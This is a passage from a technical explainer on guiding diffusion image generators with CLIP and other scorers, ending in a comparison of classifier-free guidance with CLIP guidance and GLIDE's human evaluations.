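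Averaging also flattens the isolated high scores that adversarial examples exploit. Suppose the score is zero everywhere except for a spike of height 1 and width 0.01. Averaging over Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.9 lowers the peak to about 0.004, and a standard deviation of 0.1 lowers it to about 0.04.

Noise training probably protects least near the end of sampling, when $\sigma$ is small. This is an inference from the formula, and Shen and colleagues did not measure it. On the 1,000-step schedule of Ho and colleagues, $\sigma$ stays above 0.9 for roughly the first 600 steps of sampling and falls to 0.1 only about 27 steps before the end. Guidance also shifts the image least near the end, because the shift is multiplied by $\Sigma$, so the weaker protection may do limited damage.

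The bound allows a larger change in score when every pixel shifts slightly than when only one does, because distance adds up over all the pixel values. If the 12,288 values of a GLIDE base image run from −1 to 1 and each one shifts by 0.01, the image moves a distance of about 1.1. At $\sigma=0.9$, the bound then allows the score to change by 0.98. At $\sigma=0.1$, it allows a change of almost 9, so it has no effect, since a cosine can change by at most 2.

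Shen and colleagues also bound how fast the gradient itself changes, which is what $S_g$ samples. They state the bound as $2C/\sigma$, but the integrals in their proof come to $2C/\sigma^2$. With $C=1$, the bound from the proof is about 2.5 at $\sigma=0.9$ and 200 at $\sigma=0.1$. A steadier gradient makes the straight-line approximation behind the guided step more accurate. They also show that an upper bound on the error of a common noise-free sampler grows with the gradient's rate of change, so guidance with a rougher scorer may need more sampling steps.

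The bound in this proof does not strictly apply to a trained noised CLIP, which only approximates the averaged loss. The proof blurs a fixed loss, whereas training on noisy images adjusts the encoder to match each noisy image to its caption. The resulting encoder may well be smoother than public CLIP. Shen and colleagues themselves expect noise-trained scorers to remain subject to adversarial gradients, partly because the gradients of a classifier trained against adversarial examples looked more like real objects.

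### GLIDE's noised CLIP

For GLIDE, Nichol and colleagues trained CLIP models on noisy images from the start. The image encoder $f(x_t,t)$ took both the noisy image $x_t$ and the step number $t$ as inputs. They kept the original CLIP training objective and used the same noise schedule as the diffusion model that the encoder would guide.

The step number matters because the same speckled pattern could be noise at one step and real texture at another. *Critic-Guided Reinforcement Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2026) reports supporting evidence from a different kind of scorer. A critic designed to take account of the step classified 43.25% of noisy latents correctly, compared with 29.75% for a standard critic.

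GLIDE's encoder was a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and processes them as a sequence. It divided each 64 by 64 pixel image into 256 patches of 4 by 4 pixels. Nichol and colleagues trained it for 390,000 iterations with a batch size of 32,000. Half the data came from CLIP's training set and half from the training set of DALL-E, an earlier OpenAI image generator. They then fine-tuned the final model for 30,000 iterations on a broader set of internet images.

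The main training run processed about 12.5 billion image–caption pairs, counting repeats, which is 31 times the number of pairs in the original CLIP dataset. Few groups outside large laboratories could afford this, but OpenAI released a smaller noised CLIP trained on filtered data.

Nichol and colleagues retrained CLIP on noisy images because the images produced during sampling differ from those in CLIP's original training data. They suspected that public CLIP needed extra tricks to guide a diffusion model because it had never learned to recognise noisy or blurry images, such as the blurry estimates of the clean image made early in sampling.

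To test this, they trained a mid-sized noised CLIP on the original CLIP dataset and used it, at a fixed guidance scale of 15, to guide a diffusion model trained only on ImageNet. The diffusion model required a category label at every step, so they gave it a different random one each time. GLIDE's upsampler, a second diffusion model that adds detail, then enlarged the images from 64 to 256 pixels across. They compared the results with images from a popular program by Katherine Crowson, which guides with public CLIP and relies on image augmentations and extra loss terms.

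Nichol and colleagues judged the images from the simpler noised method to be as good or better, and concluded that noise training helps. The evidence is thin, because they compared sample images by eye and reported no scores or human ratings for this test. The two pipelines also differed in other ways besides the CLIP model. Crowson's program worked directly at 256 pixels with a different ImageNet diffusion model, while the noised method worked at 64 pixels and relied on GLIDE's upsampler, which was trained with captions, for the fine detail. Some of the improvement could have come from the upsampler. A cleaner test would change only the encoder and keep the diffusion model, resolution and losses the same.

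### Fine-tuning a public encoder

Training only the image encoder of public CLIP to handle noise takes much less compute than training a new CLIP from scratch. Liu, Park and colleagues (2021) did this without captions in *More Control for Free! Image Synthesis with Semantic Diffusion Guidance*. They made a copy, $\tilde f$, of the public encoder $f$ and changed the copy's normalisation layers, which rescale the network's internal values, so that the rescaling depended on the step number.

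Training compared clean and noisy versions of the same images. The frozen original encoded the clean version, and the copy encoded the noisy one. For a batch of $N$ images, the objective can be written as

$$-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp\big(\tilde f(x_{t_i}^i,t_i)\cdot f(x_0^i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j}\exp\big(\tilde f(x_{t_i}^i,t_i)\cdot f(x_0^j)/\tau\big)}$$

A copy of CLIP's image encoder is trained on noisy images with CLIP's contrastive loss, using clean images in place of captions. Training doesn't need captions because the original encoder already places clean images near matching text. If the copy gives a noisy image nearly the same vector as the original gives the clean version, the unchanged text encoder still works with the copy.

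Liu and colleagues used a batch size of 256, less than a hundredth of GLIDE's. They fine-tuned a separate encoder for each of four image collections (faces, cats, horses and bedrooms). An encoder fine-tuned only on faces has not been trained on noisy images of other subjects, so the reduction in training depends partly on the narrow subject matter.

The face experiment used 400 prompts, such as "A photo of a smiling man with glasses", with 25 images generated for each. The table shows the results at increasing guidance scales. Diversity is the average perceptual distance between images made from the same prompt. Retrieval is how often public CLIP ranked the generated image above all 99 real photographs as a match for the prompt.

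| Scale | FID | Diversity | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 19.60 | 0.650 | 24.8% |
| 160 | 22.63 | 0.644 | 26.3% |
| 320 | 28.38 | 0.610 | 55.3% |

Guessing would give a retrieval score of 1%, so the fine-tuned encoder steered the images toward what CLIP associates with the prompts. Stronger guidance more than doubled the retrieval score but worsened FID and diversity.

Liu and colleagues' tables do not compare the fine-tuned encoder with the original public one, so it is unclear from them how much the noise training contributed. The retrieval test may also have inflated their own score of 55.3%, because their guide was a fine-tuned copy of the CLIP model used for the test, trained to reproduce its encodings. They discounted a rival method's score of 74.9% because that method had optimised directly against the same model.

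## Using public CLIP models without retraining them

In early 2021 anyone could download CLIP's weights, but few people could afford to retrain the model. Artists and independent programmers used it as it was and worked out by experiment how to get a usable gradient from it.

### Optimising a generator's input

Ryan Murdock's program Big Sleep, from January 2021, connected CLIP to BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet. It kept both networks' weights fixed and adjusted only the generator's input, the list of numbers from which BigGAN makes a picture, until CLIP gave the picture a high similarity to the prompt. Katherine Crowson did the same with VQGAN, a generator that builds a picture from a grid of learned codes. Crowson, Biderman and colleagues described the method in *VQGAN-CLIP* (2022), about a year after its release in April 2021. They acknowledged that Murdock had developed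 a very similar combination at the same time but had not released it.

VQGAN-CLIP starts from an image of random pixels and runs 400 rounds of optimisation. Each round decodes the codes into an image, makes many randomly cropped and distorted copies, and measures how far each copy's CLIP vector lies from the prompt's. It then averages these distances and backpropagates to the codes. The distance is a "squared spherical distance", which Crowson's code computes from the unit-length vectors $u$ and $v$ as

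$$2\arcsin^2\!\left(\frac{\|u-v\|}{2}\right) = \frac{\theta^2}{2}$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between them. The two sides are equal because $\|u-v\| = 2\sin(\theta/2)$. Lowering this distance is almost the same as raising the cosine, since

$$-\nabla\frac{\theta^2}{2} = \frac{\theta}{\sin\theta}\,\nabla\cos\theta$$

For cosines between 0.2 and 0.3, the factor $\theta/\sin\theta$ is between 1.3 and 1.4, so each copy gets a slightly harder push in the same direction as before.

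Crowson and colleagues used many altered copies of each image because the gradient from a single image was noisy. A picture of a waterfall still shows a waterfall after a crop, a flip or a small change of colour, so averaging the gradient over these copies keeps the part that concerns the waterfall and reduces the rest. The images still tended to contain patches of unwanted texture, and a penalty on the size of the codes made the images more coherent.

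Human raters scored how well images matched their prompts from 1 to 5, giving VQGAN-CLIP an average of 4.6 and the CLIP-guided version of GLIDE that OpenAI released 3.3. The comparison used only 12 prompts, which Crowson and colleagues chose, and raters were told to put the match ahead of image quality. The released GLIDE was also much smaller than the model in OpenAI's paper. VQGAN-CLIP took 188 seconds per image on a V100 graphics card, while GLIDE took about 10. But VQGAN-CLIP required no new training, and Crowson and colleagues estimated that GLIDE would have to produce about 384,000 images before its total computation, including training, was less than VQGAN-CLIP's.

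In VQGAN-CLIP, only the generator and the penalty keep the image plausible, and the user can run the optimisation for any number of steps. In guided diffusion, the diffusion model also corrects the image at every step by denoising what CLIP has just changed.

### The diffusion notebook, step by step

Later in 2021, Crowson published notebooks (programs run from a web browser on a remote graphics card) that replaced VQGAN with OpenAI's ImageNet diffusion models. One made images 256 pixels wide and the other 512. Nichol and colleagues compared this method with their noised CLIP. At each sampling step, the code does the following.

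1. Run the diffusion model on $x_t$ and form the clean-image estimate $\hat x_0$.
2. Blend the estimate with the noisy image: $\tilde x = \sigma_t\,\hat x_0 + (1-\sigma_t)\,x_t$, where $\sigma_t=\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$ is the weight of the noise in $x_t$.
3. Cut random square crops, or "cutouts", from $\tilde x$ and shrink each to the size that CLIP accepts.
4. Encode every crop with public CLIP, compute $\theta^2/2$ between its vector and the prompt's, and average over the crops.
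5. Multiply the average by the CLIP guidance scale. Add a penalty for rough pixels and another for out-of-range colours, each with its own multiplier.
6. Backpropagate the total to $x_t$ and reverse the sign, so that the gradient points toward a lower loss.
7. Multiply the gradient by $\Sigma$, add it to the diffusion model's mean, and add fresh noise. There is no separate $s$ here, because step 5 has already applied the scale.

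The blend keeps heavy noise out of CLIP's input. At the start, $\sigma_t$ is close to 1, so the blend is almost entirely the clean-image estimate. The estimate still has a weight of 0.96 halfway through the schedule used by Ho and colleagues. Near the end, the blend is mostly $x_t$, which by then is nearly clean. If the estimate itself contained no noise, the noise left in the blend would have a standard deviation of $\sigma_t(1-\sigma_t)$, which would peak at 0.25 about 165 steps before the end of a 1,000-step run. However, public CLIP still receives blurry estimates, because the blend does not sharpen them.

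The public CLIP model in this code takes images 224 pixels wide, and the crops range from that width to the full width of the picture. In a 256-pixel picture, every crop covers at least 77% of the area, so the crops differ mainly by small shifts. In a 512-pixel picture, the smallest crops cover 19%. CLIP compares each crop with the whole prompt, even when the crop contains only a corner of the scene, and this produces other artefacts.

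The roughness penalty is the average squared difference between horizontally and vertically neighbouring pixel values. It discourages leftover noise and fine speckle. The colour penalty is the average squared amount by which values of $\hat x_0$ fall outside the range −1 to 1. Early in sampling, the estimate amplifies any error in the predicted noise and can overshoot that range by a lot.

The roughness and range penalties are both weak at common settings. *CLIP Guided Diffusion*, the programmer afiaka87's packaged version of the notebook, has default multipliers of 1,000 for CLIP, 150 for roughness and 50 for range. If the cosine rises from 0.25 to 0.26 and the typical difference between neighbouring pixels doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, the CLIP term falls by 13.6 and the roughness term rises by only 9, so the rougher image has the lower loss.

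In the target distribution described earlier for the guided step, a drop of 13.6 in the loss makes an image nearly 800,000 times as probable.

### Settings and instability

Later programs kept the structure of the loop but changed its settings. Crowson (crowsonkb) published a rewrite, *CLIP Guided Diffusion, version 2*. Disco Diffusion, a widely used art program, added many options, and OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmagic.models.editors.disco_diffusion.guider* reimplements its guidance. AlanB published a version for Stable Diffusion that changes more than the settings.

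| Program | CLIP scale | Crops per step | Roughness multiplier | Range multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package by afiaka87 | 1,000 | 16 | 150 | 50 |
| Version 2 by crowsonkb | 2,000 | 32 | none | none |
| Disco Diffusion, from OpenMMLab | 5,000 | 64 | 0 | 150 |
| Stable Diffusion, from AlanB | 100 | 4 | none | none |

Three-quarters of Disco Diffusion's 64 crops show the whole frame for the first 400 of 1,000 steps, while the layout is forming, and a quarter do after that.

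Users had to tune all of this by hand. On a page for trying the package online, afiaka87 called generation "somewhat unstable" and warned that some captions needed different values for all three multipliers. Suitable CLIP scales also differed by orders of magnitude between diffusion models. afiaka87 found that 1,000 to 2,000 worked well for most of them, but recommended starting at 5 for the 64-pixel model, with a roughness multiplier of 0.00001. That model uses a different noise schedule, but according to the package's instructions, the reason for the difference is unclear.

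The programs also have safeguards. Disco Diffusion scales the gradient down whenever its root-mean-square size exceeds 0.05. If the calculation produces undefined values, the code skips guidance for that step. While the size limit is in force, raising all the multipliers together has no effect, and raising only the CLIP scale changes the gradient's direction but not its size.

Crowson's second version instead takes a smaller step when guidance would move the image too far, so a higher CLIP scale automatically means more steps. Crowson says this happens mainly at the start of sampling, because guidance disturbs the image most at high noise levels. Smaller steps had the same benefit in the earlier one-dimensional example. *CLIP Guided Diffusion*, a short log of two test runs on the prompt "a red ball", also calls it risky to use fewer than 250 steps.

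An enthusiast, chrissarmstrong (2021), ran batches of 50 or 100 images overnight and kept the 5–10% he liked best. He rejected images on taste as well as for failures, but his selection suggests that galleries from the period show the method's best results.

### Training-free guidance

Nothing in the notebook's loop depends on the scorer being CLIP. Any network that accepts clean images and has a usable gradient could take its place. Bansal, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Guidance for Diffusion Models*, turned this into a general algorithm and tested it with CLIP, a face recogniser, an object detector and a network that outlines objects. For a network $f$, a target $c$ and a loss $\ell$ that is low when the output matches the target, they correct the predicted noise:

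$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t) + s(t)\,\nabla_{x_t}\,\ell\big(c, f(\hat x_0)\big)$$

They call this forward guidance. It has the same form as classifier guidance for samplers that add no fresh noise, except that the scorer receives the clean-image estimate instead of the noisy image. The estimate is used alone, without Crowson's blending.

Forward guidance sometimes produced realistic images that did not match the target well enough. A larger $s(t)$ often made sampling unstable, because the image moved away from plausible images faster than the diffusion model could bring it back. Bansal and colleagues therefore added an optional second stage, backward guidance. It searches for a change $\Delta$ to the clean-image estimate that minimises $\ell(c, f(\hat x_0+\Delta))$, taking several gradient descent steps from $\Delta=0$ without differentiating through the diffusion model.

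The sampler then has to express that change as a change in the predicted noise. The noisy image $x_t$ must stay the same, so if its clean part grows by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,\Delta$, its noise part must shrink by as much:

$$\hat\epsilon \leftarrow \hat\epsilon - \sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_t}{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\;\Delta$$

Each of these gradient steps takes little compute because it passes through only the scorer. But the search changes pixels freely to raise a fixed network's score, which is also how researchers make adversarial examples. The diffusion model can correct the result only at the next denoising step.

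Neither stage prevented artefacts. Bansal and colleagues tried lowering the guidance strength and found that, for complex scorers, there was sometimes no setting that gave both a realistic image and a good match. Their remedy was to repeat each step. After computing $x_{t-1}$, the sampler adds enough noise to return to level $t$,

$$x_t' = \sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}}\;x_{t-1} + \sqrt{1-\frac{\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}}\;\epsilon'$$

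and denoises again with guidance. It does this $k$ times before moving on. Each round gives the diffusion model another chance to fit the scorer's changes into a coherent picture. In an example guided by an outline of the objects, the images became more harmonious as $k$ rose from 1 to 4 to 10. The price is proportional, so a 50-step run with $k=8$ requires 400 guided evaluations.

Like Universal Guidance, published a month earlier, *FreeDoM* (2023) uses an existing network, such as a face detector, without retraining it. It builds an "energy function" from the network, whose value is low when the image meets the condition. The function is "time-independent", meaning that it uses the same network at every noise level, unlike a noised CLIP, which takes the step number as an input. *FreeDoM* reports results for both pixel-space and latent diffusion models.

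### Scoring an average image

These methods share an approximation. Write $r(x_0)$ for the score of a clean image. The exact guidance term, given earlier for CLIP similarity, exponentiates the scores and then averages them. Training-free guidance averages the images first and scores the result:

$$\log\mathbb E\big[e^{s\,r(x_0)}\,\big|\,x_t\big] \quad\text{becomes}\quad s\,r\big(\mathbb E[x_0\mid x_t]\big)$$

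In a simple example, two clean images are equally likely, $A$ with a score of 1 and $B$ with a score of 0. The clean-image estimate is a blend of the two, and the scorer gives it 0.1. With $s=1$, the exact term is $\log\frac{1+e}{2}$, or 0.62. With $s=10$, it is 9.3, or 0.93 per unit of $s$. The approximation gives 0.1 per unit of $s$ in both cases. Part of the gap comes from blending the images before scoring them, which turns an average score of 0.5 into 0.1. The rest comes from leaving out the exponential, which would give high-scoring images more weight.

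The sampler uses only the gradient, so an error in the value would be harmless if the slope were right. Differentiating Bayes' rule shows how the clean-image estimate responds to a change in the noisy image:

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb E[x_0\mid x_t]}{\partial x_t} = \frac{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_0\mid x_t)$$

The covariance describes how the possible clean images differ from one another. Here there are only two, so they differ in a single direction, $A-B$. Both the exact gradient and the approximate one must lie along it. Leaving out the factor $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}/(1-\bar\alpha_t)$, the exact gradient for $s=1$ is $0.23\,(A-B)$, which pushes the sample toward the better image. The approximate gradient is

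$$\tfrac14\,m\,(A-B)$$

where $m$ is the slope of the score at the midpoint, measured along the line from $B$ to $A$ and counting the whole line as one unit of distance.

If the score rose steadily from 0 to 1 along that line, $m$ would be 1 and the approximation would be nearly right, but a score of 0.1 at the midpoint means the rise is not steady. If the score is flat there, $m$ is zero and guidance stops, even though one of the two images is clearly better. If the score is falling there, guidance pushes the sample toward $B$. Guidance therefore depends on how the scorer behaves on a double exposure, a kind of image it may never have seen in training.

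The approximation improves as sampling goes on, because the possible clean images become more alike. But $\Sigma$ makes guidance move the image furthest in the early steps, when the approximation is worst. Bansal and colleagues relied on the observation that the clean-image estimate, though imperfect, is still good enough for an ordinary network to use. They did not derive a bound on the approximation's error.

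A later version of the package by afiaka87 has an option to skip CLIP for the first 20% of steps, on the grounds that CLIP guidance does not help with pure noise. CLIP then runs on every fourth step for the next 50% and on every step for the last 30%, which cuts the number of guided steps by more than half. According to the instructions, this and two related options save 10 to 30 seconds.

### What the gradient costs

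As with the classifiers tested earlier, using the clean-image estimate requires backpropagating through the diffusion network. Sampling without guidance needs only a forward pass, so the program can discard each layer's values once the next layer has used them. With backpropagation, the program has to keep those values or recompute them. *CLIP-Guided-Diffusion*, nerdyrodent's local copy of the notebook, listed typical memory needs of 10 GB for 256-pixel images and 18 GB for 512-pixel ones, more than most home graphics cards had in 2021.

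Some programs avoid backpropagating through the denoising network by treating the predicted noise as a constant. The gradient with respect to $x_t$ is then just the scorer's gradient with respect to the estimate, divided by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$. This drops the covariance in the formula above, which would remove from the guidance any pixel changes that no plausible clean image would contain, so the scorer's gradient is applied to the image unfiltered. A trained network only approximates the true covariance, so the filtering is imperfect even when the program does backpropagate through the network.

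As a compromise, Disco Diffusion offers a second, much smaller diffusion model that Crowson trained to prepare noisy images for CLIP. The large model still makes the picture, but the smaller one estimates the clean image, and only the smaller one needs a backward pass.

### CLIP-guided Stable Diffusion

Latent diffusion models add a decoder to the chain of networks. The first versions of Stable Diffusion denoise a latent of 64 by 64 positions with 4 values each, or 16,384 numbers in all. The decoder turns the finished latent into 786,432 pixel values. CLIP accepts only pixels, so every guided step must decode the current estimate, score the picture, and backpropagate through CLIP, the decoder and the diffusion network. *k diffusion*, a demonstration of CLIP guidance on a latent model, warns that the gradient calculation makes it slow.

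Bansal and colleagues tested this with forward guidance only. They gave Stable Diffusion an empty prompt, so that all the information about the text came from CLIP. They used the negative cosine as the loss, with $s(t)=10\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$ and $k=8$ rounds of guidance per step. They judged the images comparable with those that Stable Diffusion makes from the prompt directly, without these extra rounds. Their evidence is a handful of sample images, with no ratings or scores.

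Most users of CLIP-guided Stable Diffusion gave the prompt to both the diffusion model and CLIP. In AlanB's version, the diffusion model receives the text as usual and CLIP adds a correction. The code blends the clean estimate with the noisy latent using Crowson's formula, decodes the blend, and can cut it into crops. It clips pixel values to the permitted range before CLIP encodes them, instead of penalising out-of-range colours. A clipped pixel has zero gradient, so CLIP cannot push it further out of range, but nothing pulls it back either.

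Hugging Face's *CLIP Guided Stable Diffusion using d🧨ffusers* let users choose among OpenAI's CLIP models and newer ones from LAION, a non-profit research group. Users could also give CLIP a different prompt from the diffusion model's. Text now influenced the image through the diffusion model as well as CLIP, so CLIP served as a second check on the image. That check is weak where the two models share parts, as they did in Stable Diffusion's first versions, which encoded the prompt with a CLIP text encoder.

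### Use in 2025 and 2026

CLIP guidance is now mainly of historical interest as a way to make images from text. The packager of the notebook was already recommending other models as "much faster and more reliable" on the page for online use. In March 2024, chrissarmstrong added a note to his gallery calling it outdated, "almost quaint". The package has had some maintenance since then, and a public demonstration, *CLIP-Guided Diffusion*, is presented as an attempt to keep the method alive. The method is also still taught in Ontario Tech University's *Conditional Image Generation with Diffusion Models* (2026), which covers it between classifier guidance and classifier-free guidance.

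The general form has lasted better because it can impose conditions the generator was not trained to accept. *Guiding Diffusion with Deep Geometric Moments* (2025) steers Stable Diffusion 1.5 with image features from a classifier. It uses Universal Guidance, which it found to outperform other guidance methods with some extra computation, and repeats each step ten times. *Scaling Multi-Agent Environment Co-Design with Diffusion Models* (2025) applies the same algorithm to designing environments for groups of agents.

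*Finetuning-Free Diffusion Model with Adaptive Constraint Guidance for Inorganic Crystal Structure Generation* (2026) uses it to steer a generator of crystal structures. The paper reports that forward guidance alone is not good enough, so it adds both backward guidance and the re-noising loop. Bansal and colleagues needed to add only the loop for CLIP and Stable Diffusion, so the right combination seems to depend on the scorer and the generator, as the notebook's multipliers did.

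## Classifier-free guidance, and the human comparison with CLIP guidance

Most text-to-image models now use classifier-free guidance, which guides sampling with the diffusion model's own predictions instead of CLIP or another scorer. *Adversarial Learning of Classifier-Free Guidance Schedules* (Pokle, Doucet and colleagues, 2026) describes modern image generators as relying on it. Ho and Salimans proposed the method partly because they suspected that classifier gradients might be raising image-quality scores without improving the images. Nichol and colleagues then compared it with CLIP guidance in GLIDE by asking people to judge the results.

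### Two predictions from one network

A text-to-image diffusion model normally predicts the noise from the noisy image and the caption. Classifier-free guidance also needs a prediction without the caption. The same network can learn both if training replaces the caption with an empty one, written $\varnothing$, in a random share of the examples. Ho and Salimans did this with ImageNet labels and tried shares of 10%, 20% and 50%. The two smaller shares worked about equally well, and 50% was consistently worse. Nichol and colleagues did it after the initial training, by fine-tuning GLIDE's base model with 20% of the captions left empty.

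At each sampling step, the sampler runs the network twice on the same noisy image, once with the caption and once without. It then starts from the prediction without the caption and moves toward the other one, usually going past it:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing) + s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing)\big]$$

At $s=0$ the caption has no effect, and at $s=1$ the result is the ordinary captioned prediction. Guidance in the usual sense means $s>1$. Ho and Salimans write the same rule as

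$$\hat\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing)$$

Multiplying out the first formula gives $s\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)+(1-s)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing)$, so $s=w+1$. GLIDE's scale of 3.0 therefore corresponds to $w=2$, and "no guidance" means $s=1$ or, equivalently, $w=0$. Both conventions are still in use.

The formula follows from Bayes' rule. The probability that a noisy image has caption $c$ is proportional to $p(x_t\mid c)/p(x_t)$, so

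$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p(c\mid x_t) = \nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t\mid c)-\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t) \approx -\frac{\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing)}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

Substituting this into the noise correction that Dhariwal and Nichol used for classifier guidance gives exactly the extrapolation formula. The diffusion model contains an implicit classifier, and the difference between the model's two predictions supplies the gradient. A pixel change that makes the image more plausible regardless of the caption contributes equally to both predictions, so it cancels out. CLIP guidance lacks this cancellation because it drops the term for competing captions.

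The clean-image estimate follows the same rule as the predicted noise, because it depends linearly on that noise and the two coefficients sum to one:

$$\hat x_0 = \hat x_0(\varnothing) + s\,\big[\hat x_0(c)-\hat x_0(\varnothing)\big]$$

Suppose the prompt is "a snowy field" and pixel values run from −1 to 1. If the network estimates a pixel's value as 0.5 without the prompt and 0.7 with it, a guidance scale of 3 gives 1.1, which exceeds 1, the value for white.

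Classifier-free guidance requires two forward passes through the diffusion network per step, but no backward pass. Ho and Salimans considered the second forward pass a possible disadvantage, since a separate classifier can be much smaller than the diffusion model. On ImageNet images 128 pixels wide, their best FID was 2.43 with 256 steps, compared with 2.97 for Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier guidance with about as many steps. With 128 steps, which Ho and Salimans call the fair comparison for speed, their best FID was 3.02.

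### The suspicion about classifier gradients

FID and Inception Score both depend on an image classifier, and classifier guidance follows the gradient of one. Ho and Salimans pointed out that a guided sampler can be seen as attempting a gradient-based adversarial attack on its classifier. Guidance might then improve both measures by producing images that suit classifiers, whether or not they look better to people. They also raised the possibility that classifier-guided diffusion does well simply by becoming more like generative adversarial networks, an earlier family of image generators that learn from a classifier's gradients and were already known to do well on these measures.

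Their method avoids this interpretation because its sampling formula uses no classifier gradient. They also argue that the guidance direction is not, in general, the gradient of any classifier. A gradient gives the slopes of a single function, and that function's rises and falls around any closed loop must cancel. The outputs of an ordinary denoising network don't have to meet this condition, and neither does the difference between two of them.

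The second argument is weaker than it looks. With perfect predictions, the difference would be the gradient of a classifier's log-probability. This follows from Bayes' rule, and Ho and Salimans acknowledge it. Any departure from a gradient comes from errors in the network. A more persuasive argument is that the sampler never differentiates a network trained to classify images, so it can't directly exploit quirks that such a network might share with Inception.

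Ho and Salimans generated 50,000 images at each guidance strength. The figures below come from their 64-pixel model trained with 10% of labels dropped and their 128-pixel model sampled in 256 steps.

| $w$ | $s$ | FID, 64 px | Inception Score, 64 px | FID, 128 px | Inception Score, 128 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.80 | 53.71 | 7.27 | 82.45 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.55 | 66.11 | 4.53 | 106.12 |
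| 0.3 | 1.3 | 3.03 | 92.80 | 2.43 | 158.47 |
| 1 | 2 | 12.60 | 170.10 | 7.86 | 297.98 |
| 4 | 5 | 26.22 | 260.20 | 21.53 | 421.03 |

A little guidance improved both Inception Score and FID. With more guidance, Inception Score kept rising but FID worsened, the same trade-off Dhariwal and Nichol had found with a classifier. At 128 pixels, raising the guidance weight $w$ from 0 to 4 multiplied Inception Score by five and tripled FID.

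A method can therefore improve these measures without attacking a classifier. Classifier guidance might still improve them through such an attack, because two methods can reach similar scores in different ways.

Classifier guidance and classifier-free guidance also behave more alike than the argument suggests. In *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective*, Zhao and Schwing (2025) trained small diffusion models on one-dimensional data in two clusters, at −1 and 1. With either method, a high guidance scale bent the sampling paths away from zero, the boundary between the classes. Classifier guidance also depended heavily on the choice of classifier. With a linear classifier at a scale of 1, a sizeable share of the samples meant for one cluster ended up in the other. Both methods inherit the errors of the model that supplies the guidance, which in classifier-free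 guidance is the diffusion model itself.

### GLIDE's automatic and human tests

Nichol and colleagues compared the two kinds of guidance on captions from MS-COCO, first with automatic measures and then with human raters. For the automatic tests, they generated 30,000 images at 64 by 64 pixels and varied both guidance scales. Classifier-free guidance gave the best or nearly the best trade-off between precision and recall, and between FID and Inception Score.

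The result reversed for CLIP score, which CLIP guidance raised much more than classifier-free guidance did at a given FID. The scores were computed with a public CLIP model, ViT-B/16, while the guidance used a different network, GLIDE's noised CLIP. The larger gain led Nichol and colleagues to suspect that CLIP guidance was finding adversarial examples for the scoring model.

The researchers asked people to compare pairs of images at 256 by 256 pixels. Raters chose the image that looked more photorealistic or, in a separate test, the one that better matched the caption. They could also call it a tie, which counted as half a win for each side. The researchers first ran these tests on each method separately to find its best scale, which was 2.0 for CLIP guidance and 3.0 for classifier-free guidance. They then compared the two methods at those scales with each other and with unguided sampling,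 in which the diffusion model still receives the caption.

They collected 1,000 comparisons for each question and summarised them as Elo ratings, a system best known from chess:

| Question | Classifier-free guidance | CLIP guidance | No guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photorealism | 82.7 | −73.2 | −88.6 |
| Caption match | 110.9 | 29.3 | −106.2 |

Only the differences between ratings matter. If two methods have ratings $R_i$ and $R_j$, the expected share of wins for method $i$, counting half the ties, is

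$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_i-R_j)/400}}$$

For classifier-free guidance against CLIP guidance on photorealism, the difference is 155.9 points, which gives 71%. The same calculation for the other pairs gives these expected win rates:

| Comparison | Photorealism | Caption match |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier-free guidance over CLIP guidance | 71% | 62% |
| CLIP guidance over none | 52% | 69% |
| Classifier-free guidance over none | 73% | 78% |

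People preferred classifier-free guidance on both questions, including caption match, which CLIP score is meant to measure. CLIP guidance clearly improved caption match but had little or no effect on photorealism. Nichol and colleagues do not specify whether they collected 1,000 comparisons per pair of methods or 1,000 across all three pairs. If the total was 1,000, each win rate has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. Even with 1,000 per pair, the margin is about 3 points, so a 52% win rate could easily be chance.

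Classifier-free guidance improved GLIDE's images more than increasing the model's size did. In a separate human test, Nichol and colleagues compared the 3.5-billion-parameter GLIDE with a 300-million-parameter version. Based on the ratings, the small model with guidance would beat the large one without it 57% of the time on photorealism and 64% on caption match.

The best strength for classifier-free guidance also differed between the automatic measures and the human ratings. At 256 pixels, GLIDE's FID was best at a scale of 1.5, half the scale that raters preferred. One reason may be that FID penalises a loss of variety, which raters can't see when they compare single images. GLIDE's human comparison of the two guidance methods therefore didn't measure this loss, which is the main drawback of guidance. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022), which describes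 the system OpenAI released as DALL-E 2, reports a test in which raters saw two grids of 16 images and chose the more diverse one. They strongly preferred the newer system to GLIDE on this question, although they rated GLIDE slightly higher for photorealism.

### Did CLIP guidance find adversarial examples?

The human test confirms that CLIP scores disagree with human judgments of the two methods, but it does not establish why. If the gradient had only raised the CLIP score without improving the images' match to their captions, CLIP guidance should have done no better than unguided sampling on caption match. It won 69% of those comparisons, so at least part of the gradient carried real information about the prompt.

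The poor result on photorealism doesn't need an adversarial explanation either. Another of GLIDE's human tests is a useful comparison because it used CLIP without gradients. Nichol and colleagues compared GLIDE with the original DALL-E, first using unfiltered DALL-E images and then only those that CLIP ranked highest among many. The table gives GLIDE's win rate at two sampling temperatures, which control how much DALL-E's outputs vary.

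| DALL-E images | Temperature | Photorealism | Caption match |
|---|---|---|---|
| As they came | 1.0 | 91% | 83% |
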